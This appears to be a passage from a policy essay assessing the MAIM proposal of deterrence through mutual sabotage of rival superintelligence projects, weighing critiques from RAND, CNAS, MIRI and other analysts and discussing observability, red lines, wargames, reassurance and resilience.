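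"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the standoff that results when rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

### The argument for mutual sabotage

The argument has four premises. If only one country had superintelligence, it could become powerful enough to dominate all the others. Its rivals would see this coming because they watch each other's AI projects closely. They could disable the leading country's project with cyberattacks, covert damage or, in the extreme case, missiles. They would do so because no promise about how that country would use superintelligence could reassure them (the commitment problem).

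If every government understands this, none should dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his coauthors thought the world was already approaching this situation, which they expected to be unstable if left alone. They wanted governments to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, to begin with mild measures and escalate gradually, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also wanted inspections, which could eventually replace much of the spying, and advised against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disable them.

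*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered the main critics six months later. It described MAIM as a form of preemption and compared it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strictly speaking, both are mostly prevention, because they target a capability the rival does not yet have.

MAIM is a proposal, and there is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence. When the American government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, CAIS AF, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's centre, proposed deterrence as one of three pillars, along with keeping the technology from spreading and staying competitive.

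### Whether a lead would be decisive

Peter Wildeford and a coauthor doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage in AI, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a small lead could become a huge one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They quoted Sam Altman, who imagined AI doing a decade of research in a year.

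At that speed, a developer that started its recursion seven months before its rival would gain 70 months of ordinary progress, or nearly six years, before the rival could start. The rival would then speed up as well, so the leader would have an overwhelming advantage for about seven months. That might be long enough to cripple the rival's AI project with cyberattacks, but it is a very short time to build a missile defence. Advanced hardware can be slow to build even when the design is known. China, for example, had the plans of American fighters for years and still struggled to make the engines.

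*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that a country that builds AGI does not automatically become dominant. The country still has to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it may sometimes fail to do so.

Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to domination. Hendrycks and his coauthors feared that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence, and other analysts have suggested that it might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or design a leak-proof missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that James Fearon, whose model of the commitment problem underlies much of this debate, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. The standard for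 success is very high, because if a rival had 500 warheads and the leader could stop 99 per cent of them, five would still get through.

If Fearon is right that the follower's own weapons would protect it even from a superintelligent opponent, the follower has less reason to sabotage the leader. But its government would have to believe it was protected. Patell and Guest think a decisive advantage may well be impossible, but they still worry about preventive attacks because governments act on the threat they perceive.

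The follower may also expect to catch up through espionage, which some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues think would make any lead brief. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Better security for weights, which both Amodei and Parrack want, would take away the hope of stealing them, so it could make an attack more likely even as it lengthens the lead. Weights still need protection because criminals can steal them too, but advocates of tighter security rarely consider this risk of provoking an attack.

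### Whether rivals would see it coming

Wildeford and David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Rendall and colleagues expected policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as nobody had experience of it. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that intelligence agencies do not need to believe in superintelligence to spy on foreign AI companies or prepare cyberattacks against them, because they do this kind of work anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja also saw no reason to think Chinese analysts are less alert than American ones.

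That covers preparing an attack better than deciding to launch one. An agency can plan on its own initiative to disable a data centre, but a head of government who approves the attack has to believe that the danger is real and close.

CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. But Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers repeatedly treated a private company's achievement as part of American state power. The achievement was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Beijing might therefore see an American company's breakthrough as a threat from the US government, even if the government had little to do with it.

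*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, raised a different difficulty, that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in two American administrations. Research is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States, and Arnold thinks the Chinese ones are harder for foreign spies to penetrate. A follower that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information to make its progress look slower.

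He worried about two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and take it for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design that really was one. The following invented numbers show how bad the first kind could be. Suppose one in 20 large, secretive AI projects is a bid for superintelligence. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm about 90 per cent of the real bids, but also about 10 per cent of the harmless projects. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

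(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32,

so about two out of three alarms are false. A government might attack anyway. If ignoring a real bid would be ten times as costly as an unnecessary attack, and attacks always work, attacking pays whenever the chance of a real bid is above one in 11, or about 9 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor information makes war more likely but attributed this to the AI race, which they said would cause the same fears without MAIM. Governments would indeed be as poorly informed without it, but a government that has prepared to sabotage its rivals, and told them so, will probably act on a false alarm more readily than one that has not. MAIM would have to improve governments' information enough to make up for this, and the inspections that would improve it most require both sides to cooperate.

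In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by invited experts, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable because it would shorten the uncertain years before AGI, which may be the most dangerous. Her argument works only if the period afterwards is less dangerous. Both sides could know that only one of them has AGI, and the situation could still be very dangerous.

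Rivals would also have little time to act. Abecassis thought a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave them no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that, in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. Even a few months is little time for a government to detect the recursion, convince itself that the evidence is sound, and settle on a response. CIA analysts had good evidence of large-scale Soviet uranium production for more than two years and still explained it away.

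### Whether sabotage would last

Frontier AI projects are easy targets for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most developers is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against these threats would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on its models.

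But destroying a data centre doesn't remove the weights if the developer has a copy elsewhere, and a file of a few terabytes is easy to back up. The researchers would still know their methods, as Iraq's scientists did after Osirak. A country with many large data centres could also move the work to another one, taking computing power from ordinary customers. An attack on one site would therefore delay the project for as long as it took to move the work, unless the attacker hit many sites at once or cut off the supply of chips.

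A short delay might still be enough for a follower to catch up. If China is seven months behind and sabotage delays American developers by seven months, China catches up. However, Chinese developers learn from American models, so their progress might slow too, and China would then need to impose a longer delay. A leader has a harder task, because it has to keep delaying the follower for as long as it wants to maintain its monopoly.

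The RAND scholars Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioned whether even effective sabotage would deter anyone. A country that stops its project loses the project. If it carries on and a rival sabotages it, it also loses the project, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 1,000 to the leader, the project costs 50, and sabotage stops it 90 per cent of the time. The expected gain from carrying on is

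0.1 × 1,000 − 50 = 50,

which is more than nothing. To deter this leader, its rivals would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of stopping it, or impose a heavy penalty as well as destroying the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM is useful even against a leader that will not stop. The leader may respond to the threat by choosing safer methods over a full recursion, and it will have to spend resources protecting its project. If it keeps racing despite repeated warnings, its rivals will know its intentions and can consider stronger action. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original claim. Threats that make a race slower and more careful have some value, but they do not prevent a monopoly, and stronger action against a determined nuclear power seems very close to war.

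### Red lines and the risk of war

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAIM has no red line as clear as those in nuclear deterrence, where each side knows which act will bring retaliation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that MAIM, as first proposed, falls short of the usual conditions for successful deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish whoever crosses it.

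Hendrycks and Khoja rejected such comparisons because under MAIM a state acts before the harm is done, so it needs no assured ability to retaliate. They proposed a red line, a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation entirely by themselves, and agreed that a vaguer one such as "AGI" would not work. They also argued that deterrence does not require a precisely defined threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently destructive", yet no enemy has shut down the American power grid.

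The grid example is weaker than it looks, because there are other reasons not to attack a power grid. Everybody would also notice a national blackout, whereas the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may be gradual and happen inside a company. Developers could also keep a few people nominally in charge so that their AI still counts as helping researchers.

Two of Hendrycks and Khoja's replies are also in tension. They say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and that early, limited sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. But a developer whose training run fails mysteriously doesn't learn who objects or to what, and may just start again with better security. To send a message, the saboteur has to identify itself to the victim, which risks retaliation.

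That risk is the best reason to doubt that governments would act on the argument. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either might accept the danger, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, would be more likely to turn into war if both sides thought AI would decide the future balance of power.

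Game theory can show why states might sabotage each other even when both would be better off without it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. Each country gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and get 2 instead of 3. In the RAND model too, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome.

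The result depends on sabotage having little downside for the country that commits it. In the example, a penalty of more than 1 for sabotage would make cooperation the better choice for both. Repeated dealings often create such a penalty, since a country that cheats now can expect punishment later. In RAND's model, however, repeated dealings made the competition worse, as did powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. One plausible explanation is that a country that expects to win outright has little to fear from later punishment.

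### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his coauthors at one extreme of opinion on how likely a preventive conflict over AI is, and Burdette and Demelash at the other. Burdette and Demelash assumed that rapid progress towards AGI would continue and asked how governments would respond, using a framework of the political conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. They worked through three scenarios in which the pressure to act early might lead to war, and judged the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms.

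Their conclusion is about war, while the argument for MAIM is mainly about sabotage, so the two are less opposed than they appear. Governments already spy on each other without starting wars, and they could interfere with each other's AI projects for years in the same way.

They found, more surprisingly, that a government would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Some of the objections to MAIM help to explain this. Before AGI exists, a government would be risking war over a forecast, whereas a country that has AGI knows what AGI can do and what a rival could do with it. That country might also have new weapons that made an attack look less dangerous. A government trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a country that was already ahead.

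A leader that believes its rival can quickly copy its systems would be more tempted to attack. If the rival is seven months behind, an attack that delayed it by a year would extend the leader's monopoly to 19 months, which might turn a useful head start into a lasting advantage.

But a leader in this position, unlike a follower, could instead use AGI to improve its defences or keep advancing. If it could keep extending its lead that way, it would have little reason to fight. The danger is greatest when the leader thinks AGI is powerful enough to win a war but not to keep it ahead without one. This seems a fairly narrow range of beliefs, which fits the judgement that war is unlikely.

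### What players did in exercises

RAND has used crisis exercises to test how American policymakers might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion, and the participants had to recommend a course of action to the president.

The players first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn they learned that a leading American AI company had crossed a performance threshold that it called AGI and wanted the government's direct support. They had to judge both the Chinese forecast and the company's claim without being able to check either.

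Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. How much time participants thought they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI.

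This is the closest thing to direct evidence that beliefs about copying affect decisions about AI, but it is limited. The beliefs were not randomly assigned, so distrust of China may have made participants more likely both to believe in a lasting advantage and to recommend tough measures. The sample was only six discussions, and advice given in an exercise has no real consequences. The participants seem to have recognized that they didn't know whether a first AGI would bring a durable advantage, since they wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. Many of their practical suggestions addressed domestic bottlenecks, for example by relaxing energy regulation and giving developers access to sensitive data.

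Another strategy game suggests that the follower may be more dangerous than the leader. Its teams play technology companies and governments, including those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments which think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and that this worry has grown over time. The developers also found that disrupting the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

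That is the reverse of Burdette and Demelash's ranking. The game is poor evidence against their ranking, because losing players have a strong reason to gamble when nobody will really die, and the rules determine whether an attack can work. But it does show that people put in the follower's position easily understand the argument for attacking.

### The CNAS recommendations

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and does not predict whether it will arrive. It asks what choices the United States and China would face when both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to succeed, when only one has it, and when both do. It warns that these phases may blur together, because AGI may arrive gradually or unobserved.

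They recommend that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. They also recommend better tracking of the inputs to AGI and diplomatic talks with China about AGI. President Trump and President Xi had discussed AI in Beijing that May and told their officials to set up a channel for more talks.

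An exercise could well make an attack less likely. Robert Johnson's study of Chinese nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964 began under a president who wanted to be ready to act, and it gave his successor good reasons not to. But Johnson was free to conclude that the bomb was not very dangerous. Participants in an exercise about "when and how" to intervene could take the danger for granted, although CNAS doubts both that AGI would automatically bring dominance and that China is fully committed to building it. They should first determine how large a shift in power would justify an attack, and whether AGI would produce one.

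Preparing to copy Chinese AGI is more plausibly stabilising, because a country that is confident of catching up within months has less reason to attack. But Beijing could see the preparations as a step towards sabotage, since a spy who can copy a model's weights can often damage them too. Arnold similarly argues that watching a rival's project is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets. The American government has also spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, and openly planning to steal from China would make it harder to win diplomatic support for those complaints.

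### Demonstrating restraint

Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it does not intend to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI one day makes this easy. This would reduce the fear that leads to attacks. They call using AI to destroy or subjugate a rival "trampling".

They identify two problems with a US promise not to trample its rivals. The first is that the promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far more powerful, and penalties that matter today may be trivial. A government that secretly intended to break its word could behave well until it had the means. The second is that intentions can change, either because new people take office or because the same people come to want more once they can have it. Chinese leaders have already seen how quickly American policy on chip exports can change.

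Public promises are therefore weak by themselves. They restrain a government only if even an aggressive one would lose more than it gained by breaking them, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible whatever the government wanted. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how their models behave, and hardware could prevent models from having certain capabilities. The government could change its rules on who may use powerful AI and who may start a war. Patell and Guest regard more ambitious ideas, such as placing capabilities in escrow, as speculative. A foreign government would need to be able to verify any of these measures, but a specification is easy to change in secret.

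Partial reassurance may be enough, though. For China to fear trampling, it has to believe that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, that the United States will get that advantage, and that the United States would use it to destroy China's independence. If Chinese leaders put these chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the ones before, the overall risk is 10 per cent. A promise that lowers the last figure from 40 to 20 per cent would halve the overall risk to 5 per cent, and an attack may then no longer seem worth the danger of nuclear war.

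Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence at all. They are probably right about a country that is certain of an overwhelming and permanent American advantage, and Patell and Guest concede that restraint would then be very hard to make credible. But real governments face uncertainty, and partial reassurance could then do more good than the threat of sabotage, without requiring anyone to attack first.

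### Resilience instead of attack

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI whoever gets ahead. Frelinger and Mueller blame the danger on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Their strategy would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It does not aim to win the race or slow it. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as they grew better able to withstand a surprise attack.

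Frelinger and Mueller want data centres to be resilient, so that a rival gains little by attacking them. This contradicts MAIM, under which Hendrycks and his coauthors want data centres to remain vulnerable, because a rival that can disable them doesn't have to panic.

In the first section's worked example, an attack cost 20 and succeeded half the time. If greater resilience cut the chance of success to a quarter, the leader could never gain more than 12.5 and would have no reason to attack. The follower's expected gain would fall from 5T to 2.5T, so it would have reason to attack only if it expected to be behind for more than eight years, instead of four.

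Hendrycks and Khoja would object that a follower that can no longer quietly sabotage the leader may turn to greater violence, and that a secretive race between heavily defended projects would cause panic. This is a serious objection to only protecting data centres, but the other half of Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is meant to reduce the harm of being behind. If the harm to the follower from each year behind were 5 instead of 10, an attack would not be worthwhile at any replication time in the example. For this to work, both countries would need defences that reduce this harm, so the United States would have to accept a China that was harder to coerce.

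*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND scholar Mazarr, combines the two approaches and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A July 2026 RAND analysis adds a competitive reason for resilience. If advanced AI causes serious accidents or disruption that spreads through supply chains and infrastructure, a country that loses the race to develop it but recovers better could pull ahead later. A government that believed this would have less reason to fear a rival's breakthrough or to attack before it happened.
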